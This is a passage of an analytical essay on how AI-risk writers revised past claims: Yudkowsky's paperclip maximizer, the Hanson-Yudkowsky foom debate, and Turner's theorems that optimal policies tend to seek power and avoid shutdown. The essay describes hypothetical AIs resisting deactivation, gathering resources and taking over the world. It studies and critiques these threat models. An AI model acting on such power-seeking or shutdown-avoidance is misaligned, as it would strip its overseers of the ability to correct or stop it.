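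"That is what a paperclip maximizer is," Yudkowsky concludes, adding that it doesn't come from a paperclip factory. This is his current reading in full. The passage mentions TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015, so he wrote it no earlier than that, and probably in the later 2010s. He could hardly have had such a detailed scenario in mind in 2003. But the passage and the tweet together make it very unlikely that he invented this reading to defend himself after ChatGPT appeared.

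### The tweets and the renamed page

On 27 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people misunderstood the paperclip maximizer, and he connected the example to inner alignment. In the conversation that followed, he called the popular reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said its lesson was "false and not valuable".

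The following January, a LessWrong user quoted these remarks and admitted starting to "question my own sanity". The popular version seemed to be everywhere, including in Bostrom's book, the *Wait But Why* introduction to AI risk, and Rob Miles's videos about a stamp-collecting AI, which a Soares blog post had inspired. Someone explained that in the version Yudkowsky meant, the AI's builders would have been aiming at a more useful goal than paperclips. This satisfied the user, but when another reader tried to come up with an example, it again had an AI taking an order too literally. In it, people tell the AI to do things humans value, and the AI notices that paperclips offer good value for their cost.

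Yudkowsky had good reason to want a different example, even apart from his reputation. As one commenter pointed out, nobody is going to build an AI to maximize paperclips, so people who rightly dismiss the story may go on to dismiss the whole danger. But "false" is too strong. The programmers in Yudkowsky's own 2016 fable chose the wrong utility function, and Soares had called the story of Mickey Mouse's broom pretty realistic. The lesson is much the same whether a broom brings too much water or a factory makes too many paperclips. Yudkowsky could say that modern training doesn't let anyone deliberately install a goal, even the wrong one, which would make the popular version unrealistic today. That is a reason to stop telling it, but it doesn't change what the example meant in 2003.

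Another commenter asked why someone who was trying to save the world, and whose most popular metaphor was misunderstood by almost everyone, would wait ten years and then correct them in one rather obscure tweet. The 2018 tweet answers part of this complaint, but it came more than four years after Bostrom's book, and the article on Arbital, where Yudkowsky had plenty of room, contains no warning about factories. One writer who shares Yudkowsky's reading blames the constant repetition of a single example, arguing that listeners who heard several metaphors could have compared them and noticed which parts were accidental.

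Soon afterwards, editors renamed the wiki page. By 5 April 2023 it had become LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, with a new historical note. The note said that many people thought the example was about an AI with specific instructions to make paperclips, and took the lesson to be about outer alignment. Its first version said that the "originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". The edits to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* show that somebody then changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was the lesson. The second wording is much better, because it reports what he says now without treating it as proof of what he meant twenty years ago.

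The same series of edits changed who was credited with the idea. The page had said that Bostrom first described the paperclip maximizer in 2003. It was then changed to say that the idea first came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and later that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the Extropians list. The description still quotes Bostrom's line about turning the Earth and then space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", but no longer names him. Much of the rest of the text is also older than the new title, including two warnings about choosing the wrong goal. One says that a safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values", or with the ability and the goal of inferring them, and the other describes an AI that cures cancer by vaporizing everybody.

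Two people objected in the comments that the page now treats two ideas as one. In the well-known story, the AI makes real paperclips because someone asked for them, which isn't a case of squiggles. One of the two conceded that the new title might spread awareness of squiggles, but said that a term's origin is "just etymology" and doesn't decide what it means now. Another critic accused the editors of removing the version of the paperclip maximizer that people knew from the record.

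That goes a little far, because the title gives the old name, the note explains the change, and anyone can read the edits. LessWrong also has a second page, Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, which keeps the Arbital definition under the old title and links to the squiggle page. The greater danger is that people will cite the note as independent evidence, when it rests on Yudkowsky's own word. When a later writer introduced newcomers to AI risk with an AI told to maximize paperclips, a commenter objected that this wasn't the original usage and quoted the note as proof.

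The new name has had little effect outside LessWrong. In May 2023, *Human extinction from alignment problems* (Wheeler, 2023) told readers of a Linux news site that computers do what we tell them and not what we meant, and gave the example of an AI "told to make as many paperclips as it can". *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* accepts Yudkowsky's correction and calls the popular version "bastardized". It also warns that we don't know how to ask for ten paperclips without getting a massacre, however precise our wording. It blames the AI's values instead of the wording, but its example still has a person asking the AI for paperclips.

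None of Yudkowsky's surviving uses of the example from 2003 to 2016 has an AI ruining the world because somebody ordered paperclips. A critic who accuses him of changing what the example meant would have to find such a use and explain away the 2018 tweet. His more general statement of the original meaning, that a superintelligence might want something worthless, fits what he wrote in 2003 very well. The claim about inner alignment is an addition. The 2003 message doesn't contradict it, but a reader couldn't have inferred it from that message.

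### Two people and one example

Yudkowsky's authority over what the example means depends partly on whether he came up with it. Asked about its origin on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said, "As far as I know, it's me." Five years later, he offered $200 to anyone who could find the mailing list message where he first used it. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, which then turns out to be most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Such a message would support his reading far better than the one from March 2003, but there is no public sign that anyone has found it.

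Claude's search of the two mailing lists found nothing earlier than March 2003. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search also dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, missing Yudkowsky's exchange with Henson in February 2004. It could also have missed the message Yudkowsky remembers. He was also describing that message about twenty years later, after he had spent some time telling people that they had misunderstood him.

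The dates don't settle who came first either. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, and posted it on his website within days of the event ending. But he must have finished it some time before the conference, perhaps even before March. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips, and that September Bostrom was a guest in SL4's chat room. Either could have taken the example from the other, or they could have thought of it separately. Wikipedia credits Bostrom, while the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* refers to "Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer".

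Eliezer Yudkowsky has said the paperclip maximizer was originally meant to illustrate a failure to control what an AI values, with the AI ending up valuing tiny shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) instead describes an AI that is given the goal of maximizing paperclip production and follows it to the letter, converting the Earth into paperclips. If Yudkowsky was using the example earlier, he can correct people who misunderstood his version, but he can't tell Bostrom's readers that they misunderstood Bostrom. He might still be right that his version is the better example, or that it is truer to the way AI could go wrong.

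Yudkowsky is in much the same position. He can say what he meant in his own messages and definitions, and he deserves some credit for doing so in 2018. But the factory and the programmers who design the wrong goal come from Bostrom. People who took the popular version from Bostrom's book understood it correctly, and finding the lost message wouldn't change that.

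## Hanson and Yudkowsky on their 2008 debate about fast AI takeoff

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go foom", meaning that at some point one AI would, over weeks or even hours, become far smarter than anything else and could soon invent things that would take people decades. Hanson thought this very unlikely. Both men have since said how they think later events bear on the debate, and most of it survives, so readers can check their accounts against it.

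*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts and some of the comments the two left under them. It also includes their in-person debate from 2011 and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. People tend to cite the whole volume as the 2008 debate, although some of its most famous lines come from 2011.

### Deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it keeps the improved versions to itself so that its own developers can work faster. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three episodes of mutual improvement in human history had substantially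 changed how fast the world economy grew.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers would be unusually good for building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without ever becoming dominant. Hanson wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them, so he didn't think Engelbart had just missed a few key ideas. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

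Yudkowsky answered that intelligence depends on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. Chimpanzees have nearly the same design as we do, but they don't do better than us in any branch of science. In 2011 he guessed that people were about ten insights short of a human-level AI, or perhaps only one or two important ones. He also thought a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008. His scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds the missing insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

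Hanson put more weight on content, his term for everything people have learned and built up over the centuries. He said in 2011 that if you gave some humans a better brain design and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them. He also expected AI projects to settle on similar designs, as most industries do, so that one project's advances would help the others. Yudkowsky expected the designs to stay so different that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly benefit that AI.

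### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became better than any person. Yudkowsky wrote a piece claiming this as evidence for his side, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate volume, reproduces much of that piece. He summed up his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He wrote that people had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and that the program played better without any of it.

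Hanson replied that this was very little evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. His old posts support him fairly well, so this was a clarification of his view rather than a new exception to it. UberTool's products had to be so broadly useful that the company could take over most industries, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Yudkowsky's own summary of the "Hansonian thesis" in the 2017 piece is also about rapid gains "across multiple domains at once".

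LLMs are a better test, and the results partly support both men. The human writing they learn from is roughly what Hanson meant by content. But in the same 2017 piece, Yudkowsky had asked why anyone would assume that an AI with a good architecture couldn't absorb human knowledge quickly, and LLMs do. So the knowledge was valuable, as Hanson said, but needing it didn't delay AI progress for long. The reviewer thinks neither man made predictions clear enough to claim victory. That seems right, though Yudkowsky's slogan about our accumulated skills now looks less convincing.

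### What Yudkowsky says he missed

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed these old arguments in a long online chat with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI can improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and so on. He argued that real progress had turned out messier than the theory.

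Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a foreseeable mistake but said it was a different one. He had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to gain abilities, which was also his most powerful argument against Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress could fail even earlier "in a more boring way", because someone could get results by using 10,000 specialised chips on a problem. He compared this to a company whose plan for serving a million users may be sound, but which fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

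Yudkowsky partly blamed his audience. So many people had agreed with Hanson that he spent his time considering how Hanson might be right, and neglected the chance that reality would be even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's distinction between an incorrect argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said that anyone who forecasts the future from self-improvement is assuming that nothing else will make it much less relevant first, and that if this assumption is false, the argument becomes incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that one should learn to say such things out loud instead of leaving them implicit.

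Yudkowsky openly admits error here, but he gives Hanson too little credit. He describes the success of large-scale computing as a failure of Hanson's case against fast progress. It was, but it also fit Hanson's account of where progress comes from much better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson had already raised, in the book, the boring possibility that Yudkowsky says he missed. After the 2011 debate he wrote, "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously." Two years later, Yudkowsky still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he said he couldn't rule out a project with huge amounts of it.

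Yudkowsky also told Ngo that recent results needed so much computing power because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", not because of any basic fact about computer science. On this view, his estimate about the desktop computer could still be right, since it concerned what is possible rather than what people would manage to build first. His expectation that algorithms would matter most is harder to defend. By 2023 he was calling for an international ban on huge clusters of AI chips, which the reviewer takes as a sign that he had changed his mind at least somewhat.

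### Whether self-improvement was "always" for later

Yudkowsky also said in the same chat that he "was always claiming" that self-improvement would let AI go much further once it had got far enough, and that he never meant self-improvement as the way AI would reach human-level generality. If so, programs like GPT-4 don't count against his claim, because people built them without self-improvement and nobody claims that they have gone foom.

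The order of events in the volume supports Yudkowsky and shows that he held this position before 2021. In the basement story, people find the insights before the AI reprograms itself. When Hanson pressed him on the speed, Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that it might take "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", with the explosion coming only after that.

The old wording is much vaguer about where the critical point is. An AI that is "smart enough to reprogram itself" might still be far below a person at everything else. Yudkowsky's institute had been raising money to build a self-improving seed AI, which would start out simple. A reader in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that self-improvement would account for much of AI's progress up to human level, as well as beyond it. Yudkowsky's later statement clarifies the sequence but also narrows the claim, which the word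 "always" obscures.

Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo kept turning his beliefs into "the one big ultra-central thing". He said self-improvement only looked central because the other person got stuck there and he had to spend a lot of time arguing about it. A comment he wrote four days into the 2008 debate suggests otherwise. Hanson had listed factors that help one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He said that this and a few related factors were "where I put most of my own attention", and that they explained why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart hadn't. Hanson then replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity. The two may have argued about it elsewhere earlier, but in this exchange Yudkowsky named it as his main interest before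 Hanson got stuck.

### The "Eliezer side of Eliezer"

In his discussions with Ngo, Yudkowsky also said that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He was thinking of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to him, Hanson had thought that an AI would need separate training in many specific domains, and so didn't think something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky recalled answering that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can design cars. GPT-3 then turned out to have a simpler architecture and to generalise more widely than he had argued.

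The reviewer searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find that argument. Yudkowsky may still be remembering correctly, because the editors printed only some of the comments and he may have made the argument in one they left out. The reviewer did find a similar claim from him, that it would be hard to build a machine that does biology research about as well as a person without giving it a whole mind that could learn many other jobs. But that claim is about how broad an AI's abilities would be, not whether its architecture would be simple.

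Yudkowsky says that GPT-3 landed beyond both his position and Hanson's, on his side, but he doesn't claim to have predicted it. If one forecaster says that tomorrow will reach 20 degrees, another says 25, and it reaches 35, the second was closer, but she was still ten degrees out, and the result doesn't show that her method was good. Yudkowsky's restatement also narrows a debate about several questions to the one that went best for him. He was closer on how wide a range of tasks a single system can handle, but Hanson was closer on computing power and on whether AI designs would converge, since most leading systems now use versions of one architecture, the transformer.

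In a transcribed discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that same month, Christiano made a related complaint, that Yudkowsky was overestimating how large a jump AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, had been. He said Go programs had been improving steadily since 1980, and his best guess was that AlphaZero, a later version, had arrived about ten years ahead of the trend. He granted that this was a lot, but argued that a clever newcomer could make rapid progress in Go because very few people had been working on it. He didn't expect the same in a large industry where many people were already spending heavily.

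Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had "fiddle[d] their hindsight" until they found a measure that made AlphaGo's result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. One frustrated reader said that Yudkowsky should either offer bets on similar future events or stop treating AlphaGo as a track record.

Yudkowsky's current view makes such bets hard to find. When Christiano described fast takeoff as economic growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000%, Yudkowsky objected that in his main scenario growth stays at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". This matches the basement story, in which the AI changes little in the world before it takes off, so nobody can judge from steady growth today whether he is right.

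### Garfinkel's criticism

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, used the debate as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of doom more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. He called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

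According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky had confidently forecast that a small team with very little computing power would write a program that rewrote itself and soon took over the world. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were weak. One was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. This shows that the recipe for a brain can be short, but not that a short recipe is easy to find or can run on little computing power.

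Garfinkel's summary of the forecast is broadly fair, although he dates the basement quotation to 2008 when Yudkowsky said it in 2011. He is less fair about the numbers. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. According to Garfinkel's own footnote, Hanson raised that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end. Yudkowsky suggested two to six orders of magnitude of improvement between the critical point and nanotechnology, and some more after that. A factor of between a hundred and a million is still extreme, as Garfinkel says, but a reader who skipped the footnote would attribute Hanson's figure to Yudkowsky.

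Garfinkel warned that he hadn't read the debate for a few years and was working from rough notes. He thought there was about an even chance he would want to correct something in the essay.

He also wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken such misses into account. That was too strong, because the chat with Ngo was already public, and in it Yudkowsky calls his neglect of plain scaling a foreseeable mistake and says he could be wrong about other things in similar ways.

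Most of the replies were about how far anyone should defer to Yudkowsky, which doesn't depend on what he meant in 2008. Ngo argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that others mostly have cleaner records because they never made any big claims. Another reader was amazed that anybody could look at a decade of deep learning and think it vindicated Hanson. Garfinkel answered that he didn't want to defend Hanson's overall performance. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts into a database by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He had also expected AI to need many different modules. Garfinkel stood by the narrower point that Hanson had been right to stress computing power and data. He later said that in a second version of the essay he would either drop his claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

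### Hanson after the chatbots

Hanson has had less to retract than Yudkowsky. By 2011 he had conceded that Cyc might not contain enough knowledge, or might store it in the wrong format. Long before ChatGPT, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he described the debate as one in which he had given foom a much lower probability than Yudkowsky did. That description is accurate, since he began by asking whether UberTool had even a tiny chance.

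Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *Foom Update* because some people had urged him to change his mind. He began by observing that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much to prepare for cars. He also granted that the new AI systems combined fairly simple architectures with enormous datasets and performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky would cite the simple architectures and the range of tasks as support for his position, while Hanson could cite the enormous datasets as support for his own.

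In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) restated his position a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that people who worry about foom think one small venture might stumble on a single extremely potent innovation and grow more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He considered the new chatbots "especially unlike the systems of concern here", because they weren't self-improving agents with hidden intentions. A few days later he added that a model could match people at most things by predicting the next word and still not foom. To foom, it would also have to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and even that might not be enough.

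Hanson is right that a chatbot isn't a foom. But he and Yudkowsky also argued about whether a broadly capable AI would come from a few insights or from thousands, and chatbots are evidence on that question. Some of that evidence counts against Hanson, since a single simple design now does work that he might have expected to need many separate tools. He doesn't mention this in the 2023 essay. The reviewer still sides with Hanson on this question because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor in a hundred little ways. One commenter bet that within a few years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code, and that the real difference would come down to two insights at most. Another reader suspected that the reviewer had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson wouldn't accept.

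Hanson's main argument has barely changed. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he puts the chance of a foom disaster at well under 1%, because it would take an advance that was very lumpy (coming in one big step instead of many little ones), broadly useful, and kept secret within one project for a long time. His first posts already included all three conditions, so the 2023 text clarifies his original argument. UberTool's tools were broadly useful and it kept them to itself, and "Lumpy Design" and "Info Leaks" were both on his list of things that decide how far a winner pulls ahead. He has also told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind. He would be especially interested in important differences of architecture between human and primate brains.

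Hanson's use of history has changed more. In "AI risk, again" he admits that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but says that in those cases large parts of the existing world "exploded together", rather than one tiny part suddenly wiping out the rest. In 2008 he had used the same three cases to illustrate how a "small part of an old growth mode" can take over most of the world if it gets a head start, as when "humans displaced chimps". In a comment on that 2008 post, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions when something had taken over the world, and said he didn't mean farming or industry. Hanson referred him to an older post. The next day Hanson wrote that success had been much more evenly spread in farming and industry, mainly because information leaked, while our form of life seemed to have eliminated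 every other form on Earth.

Hanson's new version fairly summarizes what he thought about the rise of farming and industry, but it narrows his view of how humans arose. Chimps didn't grow rapidly alongside us, and Hanson's own example in 2008 was that we displaced them.

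## Alex Turner's later limits on his power-seeking theorem

Hanson and Yudkowsky both found support for their old arguments in later events. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has taken the less common step of saying that a theorem he proved as a doctoral student is less informative about real systems than he once suggested. Others still cite the theorem as a reason to worry about AI.

The theorem concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal, even making paperclips, gives an AI reason to gather resources. Writers had defended this idea with stories and informal arguments. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

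### Candy, chocolate and a hug

Turner's agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, a world with a limited number of states where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, where reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as reward now. If γ is close to 1, the agent is farsighted.

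In one of Turner's examples, the agent can eat some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then have a chocolate bar or hug a friend. Each of the three outcomes is permanent, so a farsighted agent cares almost entirely about which one it ends up in.

If the reward for each of the three endings is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each ending has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The agent reaches two of the endings by waiting, so waiting is optimal with probability 2/3. If the agent cares only about the next step, it compares the candy with waiting itself, and each is better half the time.

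In general, if one action leads to m of the n possible endings and the other actions lead to the rest, a farsighted agent's best policy takes that action with probability m/n. In a revised version of the paper, Turner and colleagues applied this to a small grid with eleven endings, one of which represented shutdown. The best policy avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions.

The fraction 10/11 depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model had ten shutdown states, each with its own reward, the fraction would fall to a half. A defender could reply that an agent that is still running can bring about far more outcomes than one that isn't, so a sensible model would still show the tendency to avoid shutdown. But 10/11 is not an estimate of the chance that a real machine will resist its off switch.

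"Power" also has a technical meaning. A state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state, averaged over all the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). A farsighted agent therefore has a power of 2/3 after waiting, when it can still choose between the chocolate and the hug, and 1/2 after eating the candy, when it has no other option. In this sense, an agent "seeks power" just by waiting.

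An agent sometimes does better by giving up power, so the result isn't true by definition. A roundabout route may keep every ending available, but under most goals the agent should go straight to the ending the goal rewards. Turner and his co-authors therefore had to find conditions under which keeping options open is usually best.

The first proofs of the power-seeking theorem assumed that every state's reward came from the same distribution. Turner conceded in the first version that he couldn't have proved much of interest without this assumption, since a suitably tailored distribution could make any part of the world look attractive. Later proofs replaced it with a weaker kind of symmetry. Suppose an agent can eat candy or wait and choose between two other endings. If candy is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, an optimal agent eats the candy. But there are three ways to assign these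 values to the endings, and in two of them the agent waits. The later theorem extends this to any starting set of rewards. If one action offers a copy of everything another offers, plus more, then at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards make the first action at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

However, a company chooses what to reward deliberately. If it wants an agent that eats candy, it can reward candy, and the optimal policy will eat candy every time. Turner anticipated this objection and wrote that he wasn't worried about people giving powerful agents random goals. He argued that if most reward functions lead to bad behaviour, people need a specific reason to think that theirs won't. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an AI gets its goals, but it becomes less useful as people learn more about training.

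### From "malign" to "rarely optimal"

Turner was the only author of the first version of the paper, posted in December 2019. He presented the theorem as settling a debate in which some well-known researchers, including Yann LeCun, had argued that machines would have no urge to dominate because they hadn't evolved one. Turner answered that "optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources" and will generally act to avoid being deactivated. In his conclusion, he took the theorem to mean that the best farsighted policy is "malign" for most agents trained by reward and working in the real world, and he asked what would happen if people succeeded in building such agents.

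The theorem covers small worlds with a single agent, and Turner left worlds with several agents to future work. "Malign" means harmful to somebody, and there is nobody else in the model to harm. About a page earlier, he had also warned against simply imagining a model of the real world and estimating how much power each course of action would bring. A reader could still hardly avoid concluding that the mathematics supported fears about real AI, although that conclusion went well beyond what his warning allowed.

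Logan Smith, Prasad Tadepalli and Rohin Shah, who had co-written the post about the robot and the vase, joined Turner as co-authors on a revision. In it, they and Turner wrote that reasonable interpretations of the theorems did not support scepticism about instrumental convergence. This was milder than "malign", but still a rejection of the sceptics' position.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, under a new title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Replacing "agents" with "policies" was an improvement, because people build agents, while an optimal policy is a mathematical object that people may never build. In the abstract, Turner and colleagues offered to "clarify this discussion" and claimed only that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to produce a tendency to seek power. They were also more careful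 in the conclusion than in the earlier version, cautioning that "learned policies are rarely optimal" and that their results do not "mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

In the 2021 abstract, AIs might seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". The 2023 version changed this slightly, to "their objectives". The old phrase suggests that an agent adopts whatever reward function its makers write down, which Turner no longer believed by 2023.

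### How other people used it

One researcher told Turner that they had often sent DeepMind colleagues to the paper when trying to explain instrumental convergence. They said a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than the informal essay that had introduced the idea. They also thought it helped convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. So some people were citing the paper partly because it looked more rigorous than the older arguments, though the theorem's rigour did not extend to the step from the theorem to real machines.

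Philosophers have treated Turner's paper as part of the case for catastrophe. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes it among recent theorems meant to formalize the idea that AI is likely to seek power. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites it beside Bostrom and Carlsmith for the argument that AIs with many different goals will seek power, disempower humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad is criticizing this argument, and he chose the paper because most of the later theorems build on it. His description is fair to the December 2019 version, but the published abstract doesn't mention catastrophe.

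Other readers had doubted the theorem's relevance from early on. In an older exchange on LessWrong, Ngo argued that people can understand imperfect policies without understanding optimal ones. He said he knew almost nothing about how to play the video game StarCraft optimally, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wasn't going to take over the world. Turner said he agreed with Ngo's specific points but not his conclusion, and compared himself to someone explaining how spherical cows roll downhill while Ngo objected that real cows aren't spheres. Another critical comment compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which lets you give the right answers without any skill at the task.

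### What Turner says now

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training an AI with rewards doesn't generally produce an AI whose goal is to get reward. Each reward determines how much training strengthens whatever in the system led to the rewarded action. He compared reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each example changes a model, and wrote that it "chisels circuits into the AI".

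For example, a child who gets a sticker each time she brushes her teeth may simply grow into an adult who brushes her teeth. Turner's theorem describes optimal policies. The optimal policy for collecting stickers is to steal the roll, but her parents can learn very little from this about what she will do.

In a note on an old post explaining the theorem, Turner wrote that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception that can "seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". He also wrote that his paper "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" makes this mistake "super strongly". He has since added disclaimers to the paper, which he says make it "at least passable in this regard".

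Turner's later point goes further than the published caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. That caution covers an AI that pursues reward imperfectly, like a weak chess player trying to win. Turner's point is that a trained AI may not be trying to get reward at all, like a toddler who arranges the chess pieces in a pretty pattern. He calls the old framing a mistake rather than claiming that the paper meant this all along, so he has openly changed his mind.

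In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, but only "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. He later came to doubt that learned policies meet this condition.

Turner also came to wish he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. When the researcher who had recommended the paper at DeepMind asked why, he replied that the work was "more useful than nothing", but he doubted anyone would say, years from now, that alignment might not have been solved without it. He admitted that it's easy to belittle research this way, but thought the criticism was fair in this case.

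By March 2024, Turner was criticizing the wider field. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that AI alignment is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas" (Turner, 2024). He was worried because lobbyists, activists and researchers were in Washington asking for policies, some of which seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

### Why some people still think it matters

The researcher from that exchange found Turner's imagined future more plausible than Turner did. In that future, people might use Turner's definitions to work out how to build AI systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within some safe set of options. The theorem could help with this even if it is a poor guide to what present training methods produce.

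Turner gave a stronger reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), where he and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They asked instead whether a way of making decisions is retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as its goal, can point it at different outcomes. Suppose that for every setting that leads the agent to the candy, there is a matching setting that leads it to the chocolate and another that leads it to the hug. Then at least twice as many settings lead it to wait as to take the candy, however capable it is. The result covers agents that pick the best of a few random plans, and even agents that try to do as badly as possible.

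Turner thinks this second theorem, unlike the first, "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". He still finds it informative about AIs that care about things such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. So he hasn't given up the idea that many goals favour gaining power, and he mainly objects to treating reward as the goal.

The newer result still counts settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Thorstad makes a related objection by pointing out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A prediction of catastrophe also requires showing that AIs will want not just some power, but so much that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. In Turner's model, Thorstad's scruples would be part of his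 reward function, and functions drawn at random will seldom contain anything like them. Neither theorem shows whether training will give AIs such scruples.

### What a theorem leaves open to reinterpretation

Anyone can check the proof that waiting is optimal two times in three. If Turner claimed that the theorem had always been about neural networks, a reader could look up the definitions and see that it wasn't. By contrast, the story of the burning building has no list of assumptions, so Yudkowsky and his critics can argue over what it was about. An author can reinterpret a theorem only by changing what he says about its relevance, which he has to explain in ordinary sentences, as Turner did when he used the word "malign".

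A reader needs to know which version of Turner's paper to check. One person who had studied an early version complained that he couldn't find the sufficient conditions for power-seeking mentioned in its abstract. Turner apologized and explained that he had been talking about a much broader version that wasn't public yet. Once both were looking at the same version, they could settle the disagreement by checking the proofs.

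Turner's statements also differ from the other writers' because they go against his interest. An author who wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer that his paper makes a serious mistake. This is some reason to believe that Turner is sincere, and it gives his account some weight, but he could be sincere and still wrong about how training works.

Turner's interests were mixed. When he announced the second paper, he wrote that he had become far more excited about shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI its values. Shard theory fits well with his view of reward, and criticizing the old framework helped make the case for the new one. He was also recommending another of his papers as the better way to tell machine learning researchers about power-seeking.

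In a footnote to the same announcement, Turner wrote that he was still proud of the first paper and that its "more doomy tone" about the risk "seems good to me", so he can't have been playing down the theorem merely because he had stopped worrying about AI. In a further note, he wrote that, as of September 2024, he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment.

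## François Chollet on the intelligence explosion and the ARC test

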